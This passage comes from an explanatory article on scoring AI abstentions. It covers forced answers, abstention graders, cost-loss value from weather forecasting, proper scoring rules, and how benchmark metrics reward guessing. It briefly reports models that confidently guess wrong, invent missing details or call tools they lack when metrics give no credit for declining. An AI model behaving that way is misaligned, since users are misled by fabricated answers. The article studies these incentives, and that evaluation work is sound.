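A forced answer comes from a different prompt, so it may differ from the answer the system would otherwise have given. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the option GPT-4o chose when forced to answer remained its top choice of the four in 82% of cases when it could abstain, and its preferences among the options were less stable on the questions it declined to answer. The prompt that allowed abstention also included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

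This drift affects the 60% estimate for GPT-4o's withheld answers. If its forced answers to the other questions were right 80% of the time instead of 69.1%, the estimate would drop to 51%. Scoring the forced answers question by question avoids having to assume this accuracy, but the evaluator still cannot see what the model would have answered under the original prompt.

Moon tested how much drift matters in 12 versions of open models from four families. Moon compared each model's abstentions with those of a policy that abstains on the same number of questions, choosing the ones with the lowest self-assessed chance of success. The table shows how many more correct answers the models withheld than the policy did, per 100 abstentions, under three ways of handling drift.

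| Question used for the self-assessment | Forced answers | Only questions where the answer stayed the same | Forced answers for withheld questions, actual replies for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the proposed answer correct?" | +6.8 | +1.3 | +14.8 |
| "Do you know the answer?" | −5.9 | +7.9 | +2.1 |

With the second self-assessment, even the sign of the result depends on how the evaluator handles drift. Moon also planned to flag any model that repeated fewer than 90% of its answers word for word, but this check flagged every model because wordy models rarely phrase an answer the same way twice.

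Drift matters less for averages over many models. When Moon replaced the answers that the 12 models had chosen to give with their forced answers, the average score changed by at most 0.003. The difference can be much larger for individual models. In one of the formats tested, the forced answers of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model outside the main set, were about 8 percentage points more accurate than its voluntary answers to the same questions.

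### Deciding what counts as an abstention

An evaluator has to identify which replies are abstentions before auditing them. Moon used a language model as the main grader, judging each reply by its content, and compared it with a second language model and a fixed rule that checks the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". On 240 random replies labelled by hand, the two language models matched the labels 97% and 95% of the time, and the rule 84%. On another 60 replies, chosen because the main grader and the rule disagreed, the main grader matched the labels 87% of the time and the rule 10%.

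The rule did badly partly because models often abstain without announcing it. The main grader classified about 20% of replies as abstentions, and over a third of those had no phrase in the first sentence announcing the abstention. In three of the four model families, almost no abstentions had such a phrase, so the rule found almost none of them. On a reasoning model outside the main set, the grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions and the rule classified 1%.

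The choice affects accuracy as well as coverage. For OLMo 3 7B, the grader classed 143 of 1,000 replies as abstentions that the rule classed as answers. When forced to answer those questions, the model was right 18% of the time, so counting the replies as answers makes it look less cautious and less accurate. About a quarter of its undeclared abstentions had hit the length limit, so in those cases the model may have been about to answer.

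Even a careful reader can't always tell whether a reply is an abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which a user insists on a claim and asks the model to confirm it. This raised the abstention rate of the open model gpt-oss by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. But the scoring rule counts a reply as an abstention if the model says it is unable to answer, and that may just be a sensible response to a request to confirm something the evidence doesn't show.

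### When the counterfactual score is the wrong target

By design, the counterfactual score does not depend on how well a system chooses when to abstain. In the running example, it is 66% under all three policies, and it would be the same if the system abstained at random. The customer can use it to answer their question about the paid version, but not to tell whether the free version abstains at the right times.

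If a person reliably takes over every withheld case, nobody uses the system's hidden answers, so the joint result matters more than the counterfactual one. Suppose an expert answers the 60 withheld questions in the running example and gets 90% right. The system and the expert together get 38 + 54 = 92 right, and the counterfactual 66% describes a situation that never occurs. The evaluator still needs w to work out how much the expert added. The system would have got 28 of the 60 right by itself, so the expert added 26 correct answers. In this situation, Choe and colleagues suggest scoring each withheld case by the expert's score minus the system's.

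Forced answers also make no sense for questions without a definite answer, such as the dose for a dog of unknown weight. An evaluator should separate these questions before estimating w, or correct abstentions will look like missing knowledge.

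## Value to the user: the cost-loss model

Whether an abstention helps depends on what the user would have done with the answer and on what they can do without it. Meteorologists face the same question when they assess the value of a forecast, and they usually use the cost-loss model, which reduces a user's circumstances to a single number. For a language model, that number is the threshold t. The user prefers an answer to "I don't know" when the answer's probability of being correct is above t.

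### When to protect

Suppose a road authority can salt a road at a cost C. If the road ices over untreated, accidents and delays cost a larger amount L. Salting costs C whatever the weather does, while leaving the road untreated costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Salting is cheaper on average when

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If salting costs 1,000 and an icy road costs 5,000, the authority should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 20%. An authority with ten times the cost and ten times the loss should salt on the same days, because only the ratio of cost to loss matters. The rule assumes that salting always works and that the authority cares only about its average expense. An authority that could not afford one very large loss would salt at a lower chance of ice.

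*GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, traces the cost-loss model to Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. It credits Richardson and Wilks with building a measure of forecast value on it around 2000. Researchers still use it, for example in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026).

### Relative value

The measure compares a user's average expense in three situations:

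$$V = \frac{E_{\text{reference}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{reference}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

A user with perfect forecasts protects only when the event is coming. A user with no forecast knows only the base rate. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) explains that this user compares the cost-loss ratio with the base rate. If the ratio is lower, the user always protects, and otherwise never does. Relative value is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save the user nothing compared with the base rate alone, and negative for forecasts that make the user worse off.

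The invented year of rain forecasts from JWGFVR had 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correctly forecast dry days. It rained on 105 of 365 days, a base rate of 29%. The table gives each user's expense for the year, with L set to 1. A user who follows the forecasts pays C on each of the 120 days with a rain forecast and L on each of the 23 days with a miss.

| C/L | Without a forecast | Reference expense | Expense with the forecasts | Expense with perfect forecasts | Relative value |
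|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always protects | 18.25 | 29 | 5.25 | −0.83 |
| 0.2 | Always protects | 73 | 47 | 21 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Never protects | 105 | 83 | 52.5 | 0.42 |

The same forecasts give one user half of the possible benefit and leave another worse off than with no forecasts. The second user has a ratio of 0.05, so they should protect whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. It rained on 23 of the 245 days with a dry forecast, or 9.4%, so this user should protect even on those days.

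It rained on 68% of the days with a rain forecast. The forecasts therefore help users whose cost-loss ratio is between 9.4% and 68%, and everyone else would do better to ignore them. The value is highest for a user whose ratio equals the base rate, because that user would be least sure what to do without a forecast. This maximum is 0.63 here, and it always equals Peirce's score, which is the share of rainy days correctly forecast minus the share of dry days wrongly forecast as rainy.

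Finley's tornado forecasts look better by this measure than by the percentage correct. Their Peirce score was 0.52, so a user with a cost-loss ratio near the base rate of 1.8% could have had about half the benefit of perfect forecasts. Any user with a ratio between 0.9% and 28% would have benefited. The percentage correct treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which fits a user with a ratio of 50%. For that user, Finley's forecasts had a value of −0.86, so never expecting a tornado was the better policy.

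A yes-or-no forecast has one cutoff built in, but a probability forecast lets each user choose their own. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single forecast of unusual warmth one day ahead had value for users with cost-loss ratios from 0.06 to 0.56. An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that together give a probability, had value from 0.01 to 0.71. For unusual cold, the range was 0.05 to 0.71 for the single forecast and 0.01 to 0.89 for the ensemble.

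Published values for probability forecasts are often best cases. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of forecasts of extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability cutoff for each cost-loss ratio and reports the highest value. The road-icing study does the same, and states that the result is the potential value of the information, not what a user would get from a cutoff chosen beforehand. If the probabilities are calibrated, the best cutoff is the user's own cost-loss ratio, so a user can choose it beforehand and get the published value. Otherwise, users have to find the best cutoff from past forecasts, or they will get less.

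### What silence is worth

If the forecaster issues no forecast, the user takes the reference action and incurs the reference expense. A withheld forecast therefore has no value to the user, just as a gap filled with a reference forecast has no skill.

Some forecasts can go missing without affecting a particular user. The user with a ratio of 0.2 protects every day unless told otherwise, so the 120 rain forecasts change nothing. The whole benefit comes from the 245 dry forecasts, which save 49 in protection and add 23 in losses. The user with a ratio of 0.5 never protects unless told to, so that user benefits only from the rain forecasts. The user with a ratio of 0.05 would be better off without the dry forecasts, since the value of the forecasts to that user would then rise from −0.83 to 0.

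These figures assume that users learn nothing when the service withholds a forecast. If it withheld only its dry forecasts, people would soon take silence to mean a dry day, just as they take the absence of a storm warning to mean that no storm is expected. When a language model abstains, users may well infer that it was unsure, but they still don't know what its answer would have been.

### From weather to answers

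Let u_right, u_wrong and u_fallback be what a right answer, a wrong answer and the fallback are worth to a user. The fallback is whatever the user does after an abstention, such as looking the answer up, asking a colleague or giving up. An answer with probability p of being right is worth more than the fallback when

$$p\,u_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{fallback}}$$

Solving for p gives the threshold:

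$$t = \frac{u_{\text{fallback}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Suppose a programmer wants to know which option makes a command skip certain files. The fallback is reading the manual, which counts as 0. A right answer saves 10 minutes compared with that. The harm from a wrong answer depends on what the command does.

| Time lost through a wrong answer | t | λ |
|---|---|---|
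| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.75 | 3 |
| 90 minutes, to restore deleted files | 0.9 | 9 |

The last column is the error penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, a wrong answer must lose

$$\lambda = \frac{u_{\text{fallback}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{fallback}}} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

points for the score to match the user's preferences. An answer that is exactly t likely to be right then earns t − (1 − t)λ = 0 on average, the same as an abstention.

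A worse fallback lowers the threshold. If the programmer has no manual and would need 5 extra minutes to search for one, u_fallback is −5. The threshold in the last row then falls from 0.9 to 0.85, and λ falls from 9 to 5.7. The same person can therefore have different thresholds for different questions, even when a mistake would be equally bad.

This is the cost-loss rule again, with a wrong answer as the event and the fallback as the protection. The programmer in the last row loses 10 minutes by falling back when the answer is right, and a right answer is worth 100 minutes more than a wrong one. The cost-loss ratio is therefore 10/100, or 0.1, so the programmer should fall back when the chance of a wrong answer is above 10%. The threshold t is one minus this ratio, or 0.9.

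Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the same rule is the best one for deciding when a machine that classifies patterns should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in terms of costs. If an error costs 1, a correct classification costs 0 and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is at most the threshold t = 1 − c.

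The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the cost of a rejection has to lie between the costs of a correct classification and an error. The range is narrower on multiple-choice questions. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a user with a threshold below 25% should never want an abstention. On true-or-false questions, the same holds for thresholds below 50%.

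Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability of a correct answer is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. A system built for one user could therefore abstain correctly without precise probability estimates, but one with many users has to decide without information about which threshold applies.

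### The net score at different thresholds

The net score is the number of correct answers minus λ times the number of wrong ones, divided by all questions:

$$U(t) = \frac{\text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{wrong}}{\text{all}}$$

The table applies it to the running example.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | **0.66** | 0.32 | −0.36 | −2.40 |
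| Answer at 80% or above | 62 | 18 | 0.62 | **0.44** | 0.08 | −1.00 |
| Answer at 95% only | 38 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.36 | **0.32** | **0.20** |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each policy that answers is the best choice for some users. At t = 0, a wrong answer does no harm, so the net score equals overall accuracy and guessing improves it. At t = 0.9, a user would do better with no system than with one that answers everything, even though that system is right about two thirds of the time.

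With c for coverage and a for selective accuracy, the net score is

$$U(t) = \frac{c\,(a - t)}{1 - t}$$

so it is positive only if selective accuracy exceeds the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses the same score without the division by 1 − t. Some systems fail this test. On one of its two sets of factual questions, even the component trained to select answers scored below zero on average over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, so users with those thresholds would have done better if the system had always abstained.

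A system can have a positive net score and still answer questions when it should abstain. At t = 0.75, the middle policy has a selective accuracy of 77.5%, which is above the threshold, but its score is only 0.08. The score would be 0.32 without its 40 answers at 80% confidence, which are right only 60% of the time. Those answers help users with thresholds below 60% and harm users with thresholds above it. An evaluator should therefore compare the accuracy of each confidence group with the threshold.

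The net score depends on both how much the system knows and how well it chooses which questions to answer. Relative value isolates the choice by measuring a policy's improvement over a reference score as a percentage of the improvement a perfect system would make. The reference is the score of a user who has every answer but no confidences, and who uses either all of the answers or none, whichever scores better. The perfect system gives exactly the 66 correct answers and scores 0.66. At t = 0.5 the reference is 0.32, so the middle policy achieves 35% of the possible improvement and the strictest policy 12%. At t = 0.75 the reference is 0, and the middle policy achieves 12% and the strictest 48%. At t = 0 choosing can't improve the score, because using every answer already scores 0.66.

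### Why abstaining adds nothing to calibrated confidences

Users with high thresholds do not need a system that abstains, even though the strictest policy has the best score in two of the four columns. They would do as well with a system that answered everything and gave calibrated confidences, because they could ignore any answer whose confidence was below their own threshold. If the system relabelled its three confidence levels as 95%, 60% and 20%, a user who followed them would score 0.66, 0.44, 0.32 and 0.20 at the four thresholds, the best score in each column of the table.

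A general result explains why. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, draw on work by the statistician David Blackwell from the early 1950s on when one experiment is more informative than another. They call a calibrated forecaster A at least as refined as a calibrated forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could imitate B's, with the help of a random device if necessary. Let ν_A(x) be the share of cases in which A states the probability x, and let h(y|x) be the chance that the imitator replaces x with y. Then two conditions must hold for every y:

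$$\sum_x h(y \mid x)\,\nu_A(x) = \nu_B(y), \qquad \sum_x h(y \mid x)\,x\,\nu_A(x) = y\,\nu_B(y)$$

The first condition makes the imitation state each probability as often as B does, and the second makes it calibrated.

An abstainer passes this test easily. Keeping the 95% answers and replacing both "60%" and "20%" with "I don't know" imitates the strictest policy. The first condition gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, the share of abstentions. The second gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.28, which matches the 28 right answers among the 60 withheld, or 46.7%. The strictest policy's output can't be used to imitate the full set of stated probabilities, because "I don't know" doesn't show which of the two groups a question came from.

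DeGroot (1987) concludes in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* that anyone choosing between forecasters A and B should choose the more refined one, whatever their decision or values.

For users with a threshold the proof is short. A user who sees a calibrated confidence x gains (x − t)/(1 − t) on average by using the answer and 0 by ignoring it, so the better choice is worth

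$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{x-t}{1-t}\right)$$

As confidence increases, the value of an answer is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line. The value at the average of two confidences is therefore never above the average of the two values, so merging groups can never help. At t = 0.5, each answer in the 60% group is worth 0.2, and each answer in the 20% group is worth nothing because the user ignores it. The merged group has an average confidence of 46.7%, so the user ignores all 60 answers. This loses 40 × 0.2 = 8 points over the 100 questions, which is the difference between 0.44 and 0.36. At t = 0.75, the user would ignore both groups anyway, so merging them makes no difference.

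An abstention also withholds the answer. At t = 0, a user would use answers that are right 46.7% of the time, but the system only says "I don't know", so this user loses 28 points. If the system had still given its best guesses, the user would have lost nothing from merging the two groups.

The result does not rank every pair of systems. Suppose one system sorts its answers into only two groups, 95% and 46.7% likely to be right, and another sorts its answers into groups that are 77.5% and 20% likely to be right. Users with a threshold of 0.5 should choose the second system, for a score of 0.44 instead of 0.36. Users with a threshold of 0.9 should choose the first, because they could use none of the second system's answers. DeGroot describes such gaps as a consequence of using so strong a method of comparison.

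The argument also assumes that abstaining conveys no information beyond the stated confidence. In DeGroot's example of how much a second signal can add, two calibrated forecasters each say only 25% or 75%. It rains whenever they agree and never when they disagree, so someone who hears both can predict rain perfectly. If a language model abstains because of an internal signal that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, the user could learn something new from its abstentions. The best design would then give the answer, the confidence and a warning, and there would still be no reason to withhold the answer from someone who can use all three.

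### When abstaining does help

DeGroot and Fienberg describe calibrated predictions as ones that can be accepted at face value, and Ben-Bouallègue uses the same phrase for reliable forecasts. The example system's stated confidences of 80% and 60% are too high, so a user who takes them at face value will use answers they should ignore.

| What the user has | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
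| All answers, with corrected confidences | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| All answers, with stated confidences taken at face value | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Only the answers at 95% confidence | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

At t = 0.5, the trusting user accepts all 100 answers, because even the lowest stated confidence is 60%, and scores 0.32, compared with 0.36 for a user of the strict abstainer. At t = 0.75, the trusting user accepts the 80% group and scores 0.08, compared with 0.32. The trusting user does worse at any threshold between 46.7% and 80%. Below 46.7%, the answers that the abstainer withholds are worth having even as a mixed group. From 80% upwards, the trusting user ignores those answers anyway.

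Abstention helps these users because it hides misleading confidences, and correcting the confidences would help them at least as much at every threshold. But correction requires a set of questions with known answers, and it may not carry over to new kinds of questions. Users also may not see the confidences or know how to use them. In such cases, a system that abstains on its least reliable answers can be the better product, provided its cutoff suits its users.

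Choosing a cutoff has the same weakness as the user's choice, because Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities make a single cutoff suboptimal, and proposes separate cutoffs for different classes of input. In the running example, if a developer wanted to serve users with t = 0.5 and applied that cutoff to the stated confidences, the system would answer everything. For those users, any cutoff above 60% and up to 80% on the system's own scale is best.

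### Averaging over users

An evaluator rarely knows who will use a system or what their thresholds are. One response is to average the score over many thresholds, which leads back to proper scoring rules.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of Alice, who is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Compared with the best choice, she loses 2 more by taking an umbrella she doesn't need and 3 more by not having one when it rains, so she should take it when the chance of rain is above 2/5. For this decision, it matters only whether her probability is above or below 2/5. But if she doesn't yet know which decisions she will face, any difference in her probability could matter, and she can judge the probability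 by its expected loss over all the decisions she might face.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a general method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write the building block as an elementary score for a user with cost-loss ratio θ:

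$$S_\theta(f, x) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } f > \theta \text{ and } x = 0 \\ 1-\theta & \text{if } f \le \theta \text{ and } x = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the cost of protecting needlessly, and the second is the extra cost of not protecting when the event occurs. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of these elementary scores. The Brier score gives every θ between 0 and 1 the same weight. The logarithmic score weights each θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so values near 0 and 1 get more weight.

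Choosing between proper scores therefore means choosing which users to favour. Levinstein notes that the difference between a probability of 1% and one of 0.01% matters a lot when insuring a house against fire, which favours something like the logarithmic score. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects no decision, so the logarithmic score is not a perfect fit even for insurance.

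In weather forecasting, it is already known that the overall value of a probability forecast equals its Brier skill score if users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1 (see *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, 2015).

For answers, a convenient scale gives 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating this scale in the prompt. As Moon notes, the score equals t + (1 − t)U(t), so at any single threshold it ranks systems in the same order as the net score.

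Suppose a system has confidence f in its best guess and answers whenever f exceeds t. Users with thresholds below f get the answer, and the others get an abstention. If the answer is right, the average score over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^f 1\,dt + \int_f^1 t\,dt = f + \frac{1-f^2}{2} = 1 - \frac{(1-f)^2}{2}$$

If the answer is wrong, only the abstentions earn anything, and the average is (1 − f²)/2. With x = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit the formula (1 + x − (f − x)²)/2. Averaged over all questions, that gives

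$$\frac{1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier score}}{2}$$

where accuracy is the share of all questions on which the best guess is right. The running example scores (1 + 0.66 − 0.195)/2 = 0.7325.

This formula fixes the problem of the system that gets everything wrong and states 0% each time. That system has a perfect Brier score of 0, but it now scores only 0.5, the same as if it abstained on every question. Apart from a constant and the division by two, the formula is also the reward that Damani and colleagues used in training, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. Their equal weighting of the two parts is therefore right for a system whose users' thresholds are spread evenly.

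If the system abstains at every user threshold t, the question contributes the average of t, which is 0.5. The formula also gives 0.5 for a stated confidence of 0%, whether the hidden answer is right or wrong. An evaluator can therefore calculate this average score without forcing the system to answer, which was not possible with Taggart's part of the squared error. The next table compares users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with more demanding users, whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

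| System | All thresholds from 0 to 1 | Thresholds from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all answers, with corrected confidences | 0.757 | 0.835 |
| Gives all answers, with stated confidences | 0.733 | 0.805 |
| Withholds the 60% group | 0.745 | 0.819 |
| Withholds the 60% and 80% groups | 0.681 | 0.831 |
| Always abstains | 0.500 | 0.750 |

Corrected confidences rank first in both columns, which follows from the coarsening argument. Among the versions that keep the stated confidences, the best one depends on the users. Withholding the 80% group loses a lot of value when some users have low thresholds, but it helps the demanding group of users.

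Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average elementary score against θ, in what they call a Murphy diagram, before relying on any single average. If one forecaster is at least as good as another at every θ, it is at least as good under every proper score, and with a finite sample only finitely many values of θ need checking. Otherwise, which forecaster is better can depend on the user or the proper score. The same kind of plot works for answers, with the net score plotted against t. For the running example, the line for trusting users would lie above the line for the strict abstainer up to t = 46.7%, below it from there to 80%, and coincide with it after that.

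The average also depends on how heavily it weights each user's gains and losses. On the scale of 1, t and 0, a right answer scores one point more than a wrong one for every user. The net score U(t) instead sets a right answer one point above an abstention, which puts it 2 points above a wrong answer for a user with t = 0.5 and 10 points above for one with t = 0.9. Averaged over all thresholds, the net score for an answer with stated confidence f is f if the answer is right and f + ln(1 − f) if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore scores −2.05 at 95% confidence and minus infinity at 100%. Both averages are proper, but a single overconfident mistake can outweigh all the other answers in the net-score average.

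## What common AI abstention measures reward

Developers mostly compare AI systems using measures based on three counts: correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Each measure implies a rule for when abstaining improves the score, and developers who select or train models on that measure push them towards following the rule. The table gives the rules for five measures, and the value of each measure for the three versions of the system in the running example.

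| Measure | Formula | Abstaining improves it if the answer's chance of being right is | Answer everything | Answer at 80% or above | Answer at 95% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct / all | (never) | **66%** | 62% | 38% |
| Selective accuracy | correct / answered | below the current selective accuracy | 66% | 77.5% | **95%** |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 2 × correct / (answered + all) | below half the current F-score | 0.66 | **0.69** | 0.54 |
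| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | anything | 100% | 47% | **3%** |
| Net score | (correct − wrong) / all | below 50% | 0.32 | **0.44** | 0.36 |

All three versions have the same knowledge, but each ranks first on at least one measure. Only the net score has a fixed cutoff above zero, and that cutoff suits users with a threshold of 0.5.

### Accuracy and the benchmarks that use it

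Because abstaining never raises accuracy, the measure rewards even random guessing. On 60 four-choice questions, random guessing adds 15 correct answers on average.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark each answer as right or wrong, usually counting an abstention as wrong. In their example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because the many benchmarks that reward guessing would outweigh them.

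Ravikumar looked at four older benchmarks that long dominated model rankings: MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (sentence completion), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). None gives credit for abstaining. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of MMLU's questions, and in 57% of its virology questions. When the key is wrong, a model scores zero whether it abstains or answers correctly, and gets a point only if it repeats the key's mistake.

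Newer tests have changed this only a little. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine tests behind the firm's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Only one of them, AA-Omniscience, has a separate component that rewards abstaining. Another, HLE-Diamond, has models state their confidence in every answer, but the reported score depends only on whether the answers are correct. In a third, an AI agent can give up on an impossible task but is told not to use this option "to escape difficulty".

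The same scoring can affect models directly when developers use a benchmark's questions for training. Ravikumar describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave a model requests it should have declined because it had no suitable tool, such as a search function. Training the model to reason better made it more likely to call a tool anyway, even when the training consisted only of GSM8K problems, which involve no tools and give no reward for declining.

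### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, directly tests whether models decline when they should. It combines 20 datasets, mostly of questions with no definite answer, like the one about the dose for a dog of unknown weight. Its best-known finding is that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. The decline also appeared in subjects that the reasoning models had been trained on. Giving the models more computation when they answered did not help, because they used it to invent the missing details.

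Ravikumar attributes this to rewards that give no credit for declining. That is plausible, but the 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, each made up of one model with reasoning training and one without. This comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the rest of the training.

A test that uses only unanswerable questions measures something that accuracy misses, but it has the opposite weakness, because a model that always abstains gets a perfect score. An evaluator therefore needs to include answerable questions and report how often the model declined those too.

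### Selective accuracy and SimpleQA's F-score

A system that follows the rule for selective accuracy keeps withholding answers until it answers only the questions it is surest of. Withholding a below-average answer raises the average, which makes more of the remaining answers worth withholding. In the running example, the cutoff rises from 66% to 77.5%, and the system then withholds its 80% group as well.

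*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, calls selective accuracy "correct given attempted" and combines it with overall accuracy. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" covers any reply that doesn't fully give the reference answer but doesn't contradict it either. When the researchers read 300 graded replies themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

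$$F = \frac{2}{\frac{\text{all}}{\text{correct}} + \frac{\text{answered}}{\text{correct}}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{answered} + \text{all}}$$

Answering one more question, with a chance q of being right, adds q to the correct answers on average and 1 to the questions answered. It raises the F-score if

$$\frac{2(\text{correct} + q)}{\text{answered} + 1 + \text{all}} > \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{answered} + \text{all}}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad q > \frac{F}{2}$$

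The system in the running example starts at 0.66, so it should withhold answers that are less than 33% likely to be right. This removes the 60% group, which is right 20% of the time, and keeps the 80% group, which is right 60% of the time.

Since F can't exceed 1, the cutoff can't exceed 50%. The F-score therefore never rewards the caution that a user with a threshold of 75% or 90% needs. The cutoff also falls as systems get worse, even though users' thresholds stay the same. A system with an F-score of 0.30 raises its score by giving any answer with more than a 15% chance of being right.

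Very different systems can also get the same F-score. The SimpleQA paper compares a model that answers every question and gets 30% right with one that is right on 80% of its attempts. The second model gets the same F-score, about 0.30, with an overall accuracy of only 19%. It attempts about 24% of the questions and gives wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, compared with 70% for the first model.

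The SimpleQA researchers acknowledged the problem and suggested a single-number measure without the loophole, which subtracts a fixed penalty p for each wrong answer. This is the net score U(t) with λ = p. With a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested in 2024 had a positive score. The F-score has spread anyway. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) adopts it along with SimpleQA's grading categories. Others report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues note its creators did not intend.

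### One change to four models

Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how much the choice of measure can matter to a developer. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, judge whether the two answers were consistent, and abstain if they were not. The prompts did not mention any scoring rule. The table shows each measure before and after adding this check. Accuracy and net score come from the paper, and the other columns are approximate because they are calculated from those two.

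| Model | Accuracy | Selective accuracy | F-score | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 72% → 87% | 0.71 → 0.72 | 97% → 23% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 53% → 75% | 0.51 → 0.54 | 86% → 24% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 51% → 71% | 0.50 → 0.48 | 92% → 23% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 55% → 63% | 0.44 → 0.44 | 48% → 30% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

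For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the net score would adopt it for all four. The check raises the F-score for GPT-5 but lowers it for Grok 4. For both models, removing answers raises the F-score only if fewer than about 25% of those answers are correct, and the share was about 19% for GPT-5 and 29% for Grok 4.

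These models are about a year old, but the incentives come from the formulas, so they apply to any model. Whether the check was worth adding depends on the users, and those with a threshold of zero were worse off with it in every row.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve describes a system at every confidence cutoff, whereas the measures so far describe it only at the cutoff it uses. The evaluator ranks the system's answers by confidence, adds them one at a time starting with the most confident, and plots the error rate among the answers added so far, called the risk, against coverage. For the example system, the risk is 5% up to a coverage of 40%, then rises to 22.5% at 80% and 34% at 100%. Ravikumar credits the framework to research on selective prediction, including papers by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010 and Geifman and El-Yaniv in 2017.

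To get a single number, researchers often take the area under the curve, which is the average risk over all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ surest answers}}{k}$$

Lower scores are better. The example system scores 0.14 if answers with equal confidence are in random order. It would score 0.34 if all 100 answers were in random order, and 0.07 if every correct answer were ranked above every wrong one.

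Even a perfect ranking doesn't get a perfect score, because the area depends on accuracy as well as ranking. Some researchers correct for this by subtracting the best possible area, which is 0.07 here.

The area also gives enormous weight to the surest answers. An error at rank r counts towards the risk at every coverage level from there on, so it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

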